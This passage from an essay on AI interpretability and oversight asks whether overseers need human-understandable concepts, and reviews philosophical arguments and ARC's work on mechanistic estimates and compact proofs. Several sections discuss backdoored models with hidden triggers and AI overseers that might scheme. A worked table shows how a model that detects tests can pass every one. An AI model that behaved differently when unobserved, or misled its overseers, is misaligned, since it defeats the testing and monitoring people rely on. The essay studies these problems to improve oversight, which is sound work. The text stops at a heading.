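A proof that is opaque to a student in October may be clear to the same student in June. A simulation with 10^15 steps is essentially opaque to people if every step is relevant, because checking one step a second would take about 32 million years. But a neural network that is essentially opaque to people may not be so to an AI overseer, so calling a network "essentially opaque" is incomplete without adding to whom.

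Which elements are relevant also depends on the agent. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may consider a step in a proof essential to the justification while another finds it too trivial to include. An overseer who wants to know why the arithmetic network gives the right answers needs to know the five frequencies and how the network combines them, and a person can know all of that. If the overseer had to vouch for every decimal place of every output score, all of the roughly 227,000 weights would be relevant, and the network would be opaque to any person.

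Even opacity that looks essential can depend on the state of mathematics. Humphreys discusses equations that only computers can currently solve. If mathematicians found a new class of functions that solved them, he says, the opacity would disappear. The networks that multiply modulo a prime are a small example, since they looked messy until somebody described them with discrete logarithms. Showing that a model is essentially opaque to people would require an argument from the limits of human minds, not just a record of failed attempts.

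Humphreys also distinguishes a "hybrid scenario", in which machines do part of the science and people have to deal with the results, from an "automated scenario" without people. One can ignore human abilities altogether only in the automated scenario. In the hybrid scenario, people have to design representations that suit both computers and human users. An AI interpreter that reports to people belongs to the hybrid scenario. The model may be less opaque to the interpreter than to people, but the interpreter's own computation may be another process that people can't follow.

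### What depends on the model and what depends on the reader

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to say what would make one of two competing explanations right. They start from what they call the Explanatory View. On this view, a network that performs well on new data must have picked up some structure in its training data, and the steps by which it computes an answer already implicitly explain that answer. They call the ideal account of these steps the "ur-explanation" and see the researcher's task as recovering it.

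An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model if it matches the model at every stage. Suppose the explanation predicts activations s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on at successive layers, and the model actually computes x₁, x₂, x₃. The explanation is faithful over a set of inputs D to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i and every input in D.

This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the final outputs agree. Some networks add with the clock method and others with the pizza method. A clock-method explanation of a pizza network would give the right answer to every sum, so it would be behaviourally faithful. But it would misdescribe the layers in between, and an overseer who used it to decide what to change inside the network would change the wrong thing.

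By this definition, whether an explanation matches a model is the same for a person, an AI system and a formal algorithm. For this reason, faithfulness alone can't make an explanation good. A record of every multiplication the model performs on an input matches the model exactly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it amounts to a formal proof of the model's output. They don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither short nor illuminating. Shortness isn't enough either, since compressing a file doesn't make it easier to understand. They want compressions that help someone understand, and which compressions do so depends on who is trying to understand.

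Understanding depends partly on the concepts the reader already has. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi write the length of an explanation E as |E|_B, where B is the background theory. "The network adds discrete logarithms" is a five-word explanation for a number theorist, but someone who has never heard of discrete logarithms would need at least a page. Different explanations would be short for an overseer with a different B, so it could reasonably prefer one that seems far too long to us.

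Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an algorithm cannot discover a model's concepts without any human assumptions. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are directions in activation space and that only a few are active at a time. Some popular designs also assume that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. Without some such assumptions, no method can separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data. This result doesn't depend on the researcher being human, so it should also hold for an AI overseer. The concepts an AI overseer found would partly reflect its own assumptions, perhaps acquired in training.

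The best explanation also depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a "koan" by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. They add a point from another researcher, Nora Belrose, that one also has to choose how to measure precision. The five-cosine formula misses about 5% of the variation in the arithmetic network's output scores, but it misses much less if one counts only which answer scores highest.

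Rough monitoring or steering may need only a rough explanation, but a guarantee about a dangerous system needs a very precise one. Precise explanations tend to be long, so people are least able to keep the whole explanation in mind where oversight matters most.

### Concepts that machines have and people lack

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sets to describe the gap between human and machine understanding. C_M is the set of concepts the machine understands, and C_H is the set people understand. If C_M lies inside C_H, people can follow everything the machine does. The set difference C_M \ C_H contains the machine's concepts that people don't have.

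People could learn some of these from a good explanation or with some effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe such concepts as "human-understandable" but not yet "human-understood". They reserve the term "alien concepts" for the ones people could not learn. This smaller set, C_A, contains concepts that affect what the model does and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms.

It is hard to show that a concept belongs in C_A. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property Z. The activations must carry information about Z, the model must use that information, and altering the activations must be able to make the model mistake an input for one that has Z. Testing these conditions requires telling which inputs have Z, which no person can do for an alien concept, although an AI system might.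 People can still find out by experiment that a direction controls an output, but this doesn't show that they will never be able to understand what the direction means.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work including a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues to show that networks rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. The philosopher Buckner has also discussed patterns that are useful for prediction but that people cannot see. Such patterns show that C_M \ C_H is not empty, but a pattern people cannot see is not necessarily alien. Nobody can hear ultrasound, yet engineers measure it, reason about it and build devices that use it. If an instrument could show people when a hidden pattern is present, and they could use this to predict what the model does, the pattern would be human-legible as defined here. If the only instrument were another network that nobody understood, people would know when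 the pattern occurs but might never learn what it consists of.

### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism concerns whether alien concepts matter much. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as the intelligence has implicit explanatory knowledge within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Under the principle, people may take as much time as they need and use good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

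Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that either form is true, and they call on others to make both precise and prove them. They still consider the weak form a precondition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for causal mechanisms inside models. If researchers can't understand most of a model's concepts, it is unclear how they could explain the model to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a convincing case against the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

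In the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that networks predict new data so well that their representations must correspond, at least roughly, to something in the world. Even if the argument is sound, it gives a reason to think that features exist but no reason to think that people can learn them.

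Following the physicist David Deutsch, they compare minds to computers. A universal Turing machine, given enough time and memory, can simulate any other computer. They hope to prove that human minds are universal in a similar way and can understand any other mind of the same class. But a person with pencil and paper can already simulate any neural network by doing its multiplications one at a time, and would understand it no better afterward. Turing's result also ignores how long the simulation takes, which is the main difficulty for a human overseer.

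The principle is also still very imprecise, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of an explanatory complexity class to future work. If the class turned out to contain only systems that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition.

They do suggest that a human-understandable explanation should be relatively short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training). If the length were the square root of the number of parameters, the explanation of a trillion-parameter model would have a million words, which a person reading 250 words a minute could finish in under 70 hours. If the length were the number of parameters to the power 0.9, which also meets the condition, the explanation would have about 63 billion words and take the same person 480 years to read without a break.

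The weak form might not be enough for an overseer even if it were true. An explanation could cover most of what Hubinger and colleagues' models do and still leave out the year that triggers the bad code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention variance explained as one way to measure "most", but leaving out a rare trigger would barely lower that score. A measure that gave more weight to dangerous behaviour would be more useful, but someone would first have to know which behaviour was dangerous to apply it.

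### Does oversight need Explanatory Optimism?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's reason for calling the principle a precondition concerns researchers who want to explain models to people. For oversight, one can replace C_H with C_O, the concepts the overseer can understand. The overseer can work with explanations if C_O includes enough of the concepts behind the model's dangerous behaviour. For a human overseer, this condition is a version of Explanatory Optimism, but an AI overseer's C_O may include concepts that are alien to us. An AI interpreter that starts as a copy of the model has the model's concepts from the outset, although it may not be able to report on them.

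Ayonrinde and Jaburi would probably object that people then have to take the overseer's word for what it finds. They note that a user may believe an AI system's stock recommendation because the system has been right before or because it gives good reasons to do with the company's business. Past success is a poor reason if the system might be scheming to mislead the user. This objection supports the human-check claim, since it concerns what people need from an overseer they can't fully trust, but it doesn't show that the overseer must work in human terms throughout.

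People can sometimes check a finding without understanding the concept behind it. If an AI overseer reports that a direction nobody can name controls whether a model inserts security flaws, engineers can change the model's activation along that direction themselves and see whether the flaws stop. They only need to understand what a security flaw is and how to change the activation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the zero-knowledge proof as an extreme case. This cryptographic technique convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. They object that it provides no understanding, which is a serious loss for science. That loss may matter less to an overseer, as long as the proof establishes the right statement. But people would still have to understand a statement about a model to decide whether its truth would mean the model is safe.

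### Models that may be too large to summarise

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a large model may have no summary short enough for people to understand. Researchers want a detailed explanation that a person can still grasp, ideally using only short-term memory. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so fitting its behaviour into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, would mean compressing it by a factor of more than a billion. Hendrycks and Hiscott think this is unlikely to be possible, and that if it were, one could probably make the model itself far smaller.

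The arithmetic network fits this argument well. Its explanation is a very short formula, and anyone who has the formula could use it instead of the network. Nobody expects to replace a large language model so easily. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether a picture contained a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

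However, a paragraph is a strict limit, since people understand aircraft and legal systems with the help of manuals and colleagues. An explanation a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model would be one gigabyte, or about 170 million words. One person would need more than five years of full-time reading to finish it. A hundred people could divide it up and finish in about three weeks, but none of them would know the whole. An AI overseer might be able to use all of it.

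Some of a model's size may also come from facts it has memorised. A short account of how the model looks up facts might be correct without listing any of them, just as two sentences can explain how a telephone directory works without giving the numbers. But that account would not be enough for an overseer who needed to know whether the model had memorised a recipe for a poison.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar point about edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity goes into handling these cases, and they are often the dangerous ones, but a summary of only the main features leaves them out. Any overseer that compresses information has this problem, but it is worst for people, who can keep only a short list of exceptions in mind. The argument is a good reason to doubt the human-concept claim, but it doesn't refute the abstraction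 claim.

"Representation engineering", the alternative that the AI Frontiers essay recommends, still relies on human concepts. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or weaken them, for example to make a model more honest. They don't need to trace circuits, but they still use the concept of honesty to choose the pattern and to judge whether the change worked.

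### Understanding the whole system or trusting a reliable method

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, expect much more from mechanistic research. They argue that safety requires knowledge of a system's functional organisation, meaning its working parts and how they together produce its behaviour. A tool that explains individual decisions can't provide this. It may show which part of an image influenced a classification without showing how the system will treat a new kind of image.

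Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Marking the label as the important part of the image would not have explained why the label outweighed the fruit in the model's classification. When researchers studied CLIP's internals, they found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask what could happen if an airport scanned for weapons with a model that had the same weakness.

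They also describe how researchers can establish such an account. Chris Olah and colleagues studied how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters across five layers, but their description of its algorithm takes only a few sentences. They generated images that activated the circuit's neurons most strongly, then checked the neurons' responses to natural photographs. To find out whether the neurons detected curves in general or only certain curved objects, they used artificial images that varied in colour and fill, and the variation made no difference to the responses. Finally, they set the weights of a new circuit by hand according to their explanation, and its responses were very similar to the original's.

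Kästner and Crook see little reason to think that trained models contain structure too alien for people to grasp. They say that researchers who lack a concept can invent one, as biologists have often done. This is the nearest thing in the debate to an argument for Explanatory Optimism. The evidence for it is limited, because the record of biology includes only the concepts that biologists managed to think of. Success with curves and written labels, which people recognise without effort, also gives only modest support for expecting success with a system that outperforms people at a task they do badly.

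Kästner and Crook's argument from safety does not depend on the overseer being human. An overseer needs to know a system's functional organisation to anticipate how it will treat new inputs and to intervene when necessary, and an AI overseer could do both with concepts of its own. Their argument from trust does involve people, because laypeople often trust a technology when they believe that someone understands it deeply. Kästner and Crook don't discuss whether that someone could be a machine. They also cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which expects an overseer to properly understand a high-risk system's relevant capacities and limitations, but an overseer could know what a system can't do without being able to name any feature inside it.

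According to Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, a reliable method can justify trust in its results even if nobody understands how it works. People rely on many instruments this way, and Humphreys calls it a long-standing question whether an instrument's user has to know what happens between its input and its output. If reliabilism is right, and people can establish that an AI overseer is reliable, they could trust its verdicts without sharing any of its concepts. Kästner and Crook accept that understanding the whole system may be irrelevant in some cases, but they consider testing insufficient for high-stakes uses because no one can test every input.

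### A model that behaves differently when nobody is watching

A track record is good evidence only if the system behaves the same way when people rely on it as it did when they tested it. If a model passes all 3,000 tests in a random sample of the inputs it will receive in use, an overseer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such inputs. This calculation no longer holds if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

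Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden fault, and an overseer runs 1,000 tests without seeing a failure. How much this should reassure the overseer depends on the kind of fault.

| Behaviour of a faulty model | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Chance that a model that passed is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on 1% of all inputs | about 1 in 23,000 | about 1 in 2.3 million |
| Fails only when it sees no sign of a test, and one test in 1,000 shows no sign | 37% | about 1 in 270 |
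| Fails only when it sees no sign of a test, and every test shows one | 100% | 1 in 100 |

In the last case, the overseer has learned nothing from the tests, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn more generally that a system may be adversarial, which would make its past behaviour misleading evidence about its future behaviour.

An explanation of the model's internals can fail in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness over a set of inputs D. If D contains only tests, an explanation can match every activation at every layer and still omit the mechanism that takes over when the model is not being tested. Kästner and Crook propose a more demanding kind of explanation, because it would cover the model's whole functional organisation. An overseer with such an account of most of a model would at least know which parts it did not cover and could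 study those before relying on the model, whereas an overseer with only test results would not know where to look.

A reliabilist can reply that tests of this sort were never reliable for such a model, and that overseers should use a better method. The probes that detected the trigger in Hubinger and colleagues' models are a candidate. The researchers could check those probes because they had planted the bad behaviour and knew what triggered it. If bad behaviour arises by accident in training, nobody knows in advance which inputs trigger it. To trust the probes in that case, the overseer has to assume that accidental bad behaviour looks much like the planted kind inside a model. Success on planted cases alone can't justify that assumption, so the overseer would need some evidence about how the behaviour works.

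The same doubt applies to an AI overseer with an excellent record, since it might also behave differently when people test it. A simple detector such as a probe is too simple to behave strategically, although the model whose activations it reads may do so. A good record is therefore better evidence of reliability for a simple detector than for an AI overseer, even if people understand neither.

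## Mathematical work on explanations that no human reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment, wants to use a formal algorithm to estimate how often a neural network will fail. Such an algorithm does not behave differently when people test it, and mathematicians can sometimes prove how accurate its answers are. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the explanation that the algorithm would take as input, a text in some formal language that might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The algorithm would use this text to produce its estimate, and no person would have to read it.

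The clearest rejection in the field of the claim that oversight requires human-understandable concepts comes from ARC. Its researchers accept that people can understand some of the structure in a network, but they expect most of it to be far too complex for people to understand fully. They contrast their aim, full understanding by an algorithm, with the partial understanding by people that is the goal of almost all other interpretability research.

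ARC's programme still relies on a form of the abstraction claim. An explanation as large as the network is no shorter than the list of weights, but far shorter than a table of the network's answers to every input. The algorithm would use the explanation instead of running the network on nearly all of those inputs.

### Estimating a very rare failure

ARC wants to use the estimates in a training scheme. Developers would build a "catastrophe detector", for example a group of language models that investigates a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They would then search for the kinds of input on which the model fails most often, while training it to fail less often on them. Both steps require an estimate of the failure rate. Developers may not be able to run the detector on every output after release, because it may take much longer to run than the model.

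If a model fails on one input in a billion, sampling, which means running it on random inputs and counting the failures, takes about a billion runs to find one failure. A test with a million inputs would have a 99.9% chance of finding none, but a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. The failure rate can also rise after release. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

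ARC illustrates the alternative with a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions are all true of the output. Each condition is true for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The failure rate is therefore

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find this out, which would take 32 years at a billion runs a second. An algorithm that has the structural information can estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results. Those 3 million runs would take 0.003 seconds. The estimate would be rough, because each condition is expected to occur only once in a million runs, but a hundred times as many runs would still take less than a second.

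This shortcut is possible because the failure requires all three conditions and the conditions are independent. The algorithm doesn't need any information about what the conditions mean. Both facts happen to be ones people can understand, since anyone who can work out the chance of rolling three sixes can follow the calculation. The example therefore shows how much work an abstraction can save, but not that an abstraction people can't understand would save as much. ARC calls the example simplistic and expects real networks to have far more sophisticated structure.

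The estimate can also be badly wrong if the conditions are not quite independent. Suppose that one input in ten billion contains a trigger that makes all three conditions true. Each condition is still true about once in a million inputs, and 3 million random inputs would almost certainly not include the trigger. But the true failure rate is at least 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times the estimate. An overseer could not discover this by measuring the conditions one at a time, and would need an explanation that included the trigger.

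### Proofs that use what researchers found inside a network

A computer can check a formal proof line by line without understanding the ideas behind it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an ARC-funded project that tested whether knowing a network's mechanism makes proofs about it shorter. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Each proof had to guarantee a minimum accuracy for one network.

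The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number. Each network was a transformer with a single attention head, a component that determines how much each position in the input contributes to the result. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so a number larger by ten got about 230,000 times as much. The network then copied the number with the most weight to the output.

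Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this information. The simplest used none and ran the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Another separated the network into its three paths from input to output. It then had to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, because a network that gets those right also gets the others right. The shortest proofs also relied on the finding that attention grows with the size of the number and depends on little else.

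| Proof strategy | Calculations, approximately | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding unequal quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, with the trick and with simplified attention and direct paths | 2 million | 61.0% |

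Any part of the network that a proof doesn't account for weakens the guarantee, because the proof must allow for the worst values that part could take. Shorter proofs account for less of the network, so they usually guarantee less. Without the researchers' findings, the shortest proofs would have guaranteed almost nothing.

Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof used by assuming that its claims about the network's structure were right, then counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely. The proof that ran the network on every input left about a billion such numbers, while the others left about 4,000 to 16,000. Proofs that used more understanding tended to be shorter. The researchers didn't fully understand how the network copied, and they failed to shorten the part of the proof that dealt with copying.

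More accurate interpretations tended to give better guarantees. Some proofs replaced the table of attention weights with a simplified version that varies in only one direction, corresponding to the size of the number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually higher for networks whose real table was closer to the simplified one. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, though, closeness explained only 41% of the variation.

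A nonhuman overseer would have the same reason to use this information, since its computing power is also limited. The study thus supports the abstraction claim, at least for very small networks, but it is much weaker evidence for the human-concept claim. Every strategy started from an interpretation that people had found, so the study didn't compare these proofs with proofs based on structure that people can't read. The measure of understanding doesn't refer to a human reader either. As with the arithmetic network, a standard matrix calculation finds the main direction without labelling it, and here that direction is about 620 times as strong as the next one.

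Ayonrinde and Jaburi see compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source. A program called a verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation, and tries to prove the best guarantee it can with as little calculation as possible. A better explanation leads to a higher guarantee or a shorter proof. They list two further studies of this kind, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). The verifier can give a good grade to an explanation that no person could follow, so this method would let people compare explanations written for machines.

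Small errors were the main obstacle. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention table separately, every simplification introduced a slight error. The proof had to cover the worst possible combination of these errors, so its limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In practice such errors often cancel out, but the researchers suspected that this frequently has no short, human-interpretable explanation. They suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates for the typical case.

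### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often make estimates they can't prove. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with prime numbers. Among whole numbers with several hundred million digits, about one in a billion is prime, so a trillion consecutive numbers of that size should contain about 1,000 primes. One can be quite confident that there are between 500 and 2,000, but proving this formally might take an impossible amount of calculation. This kind of reasoning is called a heuristic argument. It gives a best guess based on the structure of the problem, and the guess can change when somebody points out something new.

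ARC wants an algorithm that evaluates heuristic arguments the way a proof checker evaluates proofs. This "heuristic estimator" would take a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, and return an estimate of the expression's value. It would not look for arguments itself, so its estimates could only be as good as the arguments it received.

Christiano and colleagues show how it should work by adding the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, the estimate treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

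Until an argument shows that two quantities are related, the estimator treats them as independent. Take a small circuit that outputs "true" if A and B are both true and B and C are both true, where each letter is true half the time. Each pair is true a quarter of the time, so the first estimate is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But B is in both pairs, so the circuit outputs "true" whenever A, B and C are all true, which happens 1/8 of the time. An explanation that accounted for the repeated B would correct the estimate. In a large network, ARC expects an explanation to consist of a great many such corrections, and an algorithm could apply them whether or not anyone understood them.

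Nobody has built a general heuristic estimator. Christiano and colleagues wanted its errors to be unpredictable, because an estimator that can predict that its estimate is too low should have given a higher one. They proved that one version of this requirement is very hard to meet even for the basic problem of estimating the average product of several related quantities that each follow a bell curve. An efficient algorithm that meets it is unlikely to exist, although good approximations may be possible in some cases. Estimators for a single type of network are easier to design. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) worked on one for networks trained to find the largest of several numbers, much like those of Gross and colleagues.

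ARC now calls the result of such reasoning a mechanistic estimate. It differs most clearly from sampling when no good explanation has been found. Suppose a crude argument gives an average output of 0 for a network, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is probably close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for the hundred inputs it had checked and keep using 0 for all the others, so its estimate would barely change. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

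### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always be at least about as good as sampling for the same amount of computation. For every type of network there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ an explanation π, such that

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

M(c, x) is the network's output, for example the detector's verdict on a model's response. The input has two parts, x and c, and the estimator estimates the output's average over x for a given c, called the context. E means an average and Var a variance. The left side is the estimator's average squared error. The right side is the expected error from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs.

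The full principle has four conditions:

- The explanation can be at most a fixed multiple of the size of the network.
- The estimator can take at most a fixed multiple of the time that sampling would take.
- On average over contexts, its squared error can't be larger than that of sampling.
- It has to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this word, but as a rule of thumb the estimator may not use random samples.

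Without the context, there would be only one question, and the explanation could just contain the answer. There are far too many contexts to list an answer for each, so the explanation has to describe something about the network that helps with all of them.

ARC believes the principle because it thinks a network's behaviour can depart from a crude estimate only because of some structure or by chance. For example, a crude estimate might be that a circuit with 100 binary inputs outputs 1 half the time, when the real figure is 49%. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that the circuit uses some inputs more than once, which an explanation can include. Or it might be that only the first ten inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. That figure has no deeper reason, but once an explanation includes the fact that the other 90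 inputs make no difference, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

The second case also shows why ARC doesn't expect mechanistic estimates to beat sampling every time. An estimator that has time for just 512 of the 1,024 combinations will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, because they contain more structure.

The basic principle concerns only whether an explanation exists. A second version, "train and explain", adds that developers can find it. An explaining algorithm would follow training from start to finish, building the explanation as the network develops, and would take about as long as training itself. Training a model would then cost developers roughly twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

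Neither version requires the estimator to be able to check that its explanation is true. ARC thinks it would be enough to prove that the estimator is accurate on average over the random choices made in training. An overseer would then trust the explanation because of how the explaining algorithm produced it. People would need to understand the theorem but not the explanation, as with a zero-knowledge proof.

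### Networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that mechanistic estimates can be more efficient than sampling for one class of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are basic networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. These networks had random weights, as networks do before training, and received random inputs that follow a bell curve. The task was to estimate the average output of one particular network.

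The simplest case is a single neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without any need to run the neuron. An estimate from running it on 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

For a whole network, the method summarizes the distribution of activations in each layer using numbers called cumulants. These include the average of each activation, how much it varies, and how pairs of activations vary together. Further cumulants describe larger groups and deviations from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output.

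Let n be the number of neurons in a layer. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which makes it about n times faster. The result holds for sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers, when the required squared error is no more than about 1/n². The proof also assumes that the nonlinear steps are polynomials.

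The experiments used a more common nonlinear step, the one in the single-neuron example. The researchers found the correct answers by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best algorithms were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current programs spend most of their running time on other steps, which the researchers expect they can speed up.

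The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that their output was the probability of an unlikely result. They then compared the method with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 runs. Sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when an event happens less than once in that many runs. The mechanistic estimates had a typical error below 30% even for events about 100 times rarer, at around one in 570,000.

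No human reads the summaries that the algorithm relies on. For a layer of 256 neurons, a full table of the third-order cumulants, which describe how groups of three activations vary together, has 16.8 million entries. People designed every step of the algorithm and proved that it works, but the table contains nothing like a feature or a circuit. At least in this case, an overseer can get useful information from a network's internals without interpretability concepts.

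However, a network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, so the estimator gets no explanation for it. Concepts such as "is written in French" are supposed to describe what a network learns in training, so these results don't show whether an overseer could do without such concepts once a network has been trained.

Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only before training. They used it to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The guarantees may have stopped applying as the weights changed. For trained networks, they propose separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. They think an estimator would probably need a record of the training process to find the structured part. In 2025, ARC had also reported partial progress on networks with one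 very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained, but these are much simpler than a language model.

### Small networks that nobody fully understands

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on models that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. Explaining such a model, in ARC's sense, requires a good mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

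| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | ARC fully understands it, and its estimate is much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | ARC more or less understands it, and its estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | ARC understands parts of it, but has no adequate estimate |

The smallest model receives two numbers and has to find the smaller one. It compares two scores whose difference is a weighted subtraction of one input from the other, with weights that depend on which of six regions the pair of inputs falls into. In four regions, checking which weight is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the model is wrong only when the inputs are almost the same. From this, ARC calculated that the model makes about one mistake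 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate by sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

ARC uses a method called surprise accounting to decide whether it has fully understood a model. The method measures surprise in bits. A check that had a 50% chance of coming out as it did counts as one bit, and a coincidence with a one in 2,048 chance counts as 11. ARC adds up the surprise from every such check in the explanation, plus any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy given the explanation. It considers the model fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the model. A larger total would mean that the explanation depended on coincidences that training does not account for.

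For the smallest model, ARC checked ten signs and whether four of the weights were above or below 1 in size, which makes 14 bits. Comparing the weights in four regions added 4 bits, and the two near-equalities added 22. Almost no surprise was left over, so the total was about 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly used about as much selection to make the weights so nearly equal. This calculation doesn't depend on whether a person finds the explanation illuminating. A list of checks for a much deeper model would fail the test, though, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the total would soon exceed the number of bits in all the model's weights.

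For the 432-parameter model, ARC used a more familiar kind of interpretability. It found readable features in five of the model's 16 neurons. One neuron tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent number. Others calculate the largest number in the list with one entry left out. These features are useful for the task because leaving out an entry changes the largest number only if that entry was the largest. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand that is right 99% of the time.

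But ARC could not show that most of the trained model's neurons work like those of the handmade one. The other 11 neurons have many more connections, and small errors in the analysis matter more as neurons get more complicated. The human-legible features therefore helped ARC design a better network but did not let it calculate how often the existing one fails. ARC challenged others to produce a mechanistic estimate for this model that matches sampling, and said it would consider doing the same for most of its larger models a major breakthrough.

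Some readers have tried to understand the model. Keane sorted its neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons, "bridge" neurons and a few special cases. He also found that the calculation becomes a series of linear steps if you know which neurons are active at each point, but said there was more he did not yet understand. A later comment describes the activations as moving along a spiral that encodes position, with a smaller correction for the order in which the two largest numbers appeared. Another reader predicted the activity of four neurons very accurately from the largest number so far, the second largest and the time since the largest appeared, but had not examined ten of the others. Neither reader had used these findings to estimate the model's accuracy.

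ARC expects that a solution will have to combine features like these with systematic checking of cases, and that an algorithm will have to do most of the work. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

### Whether the explanations can be found

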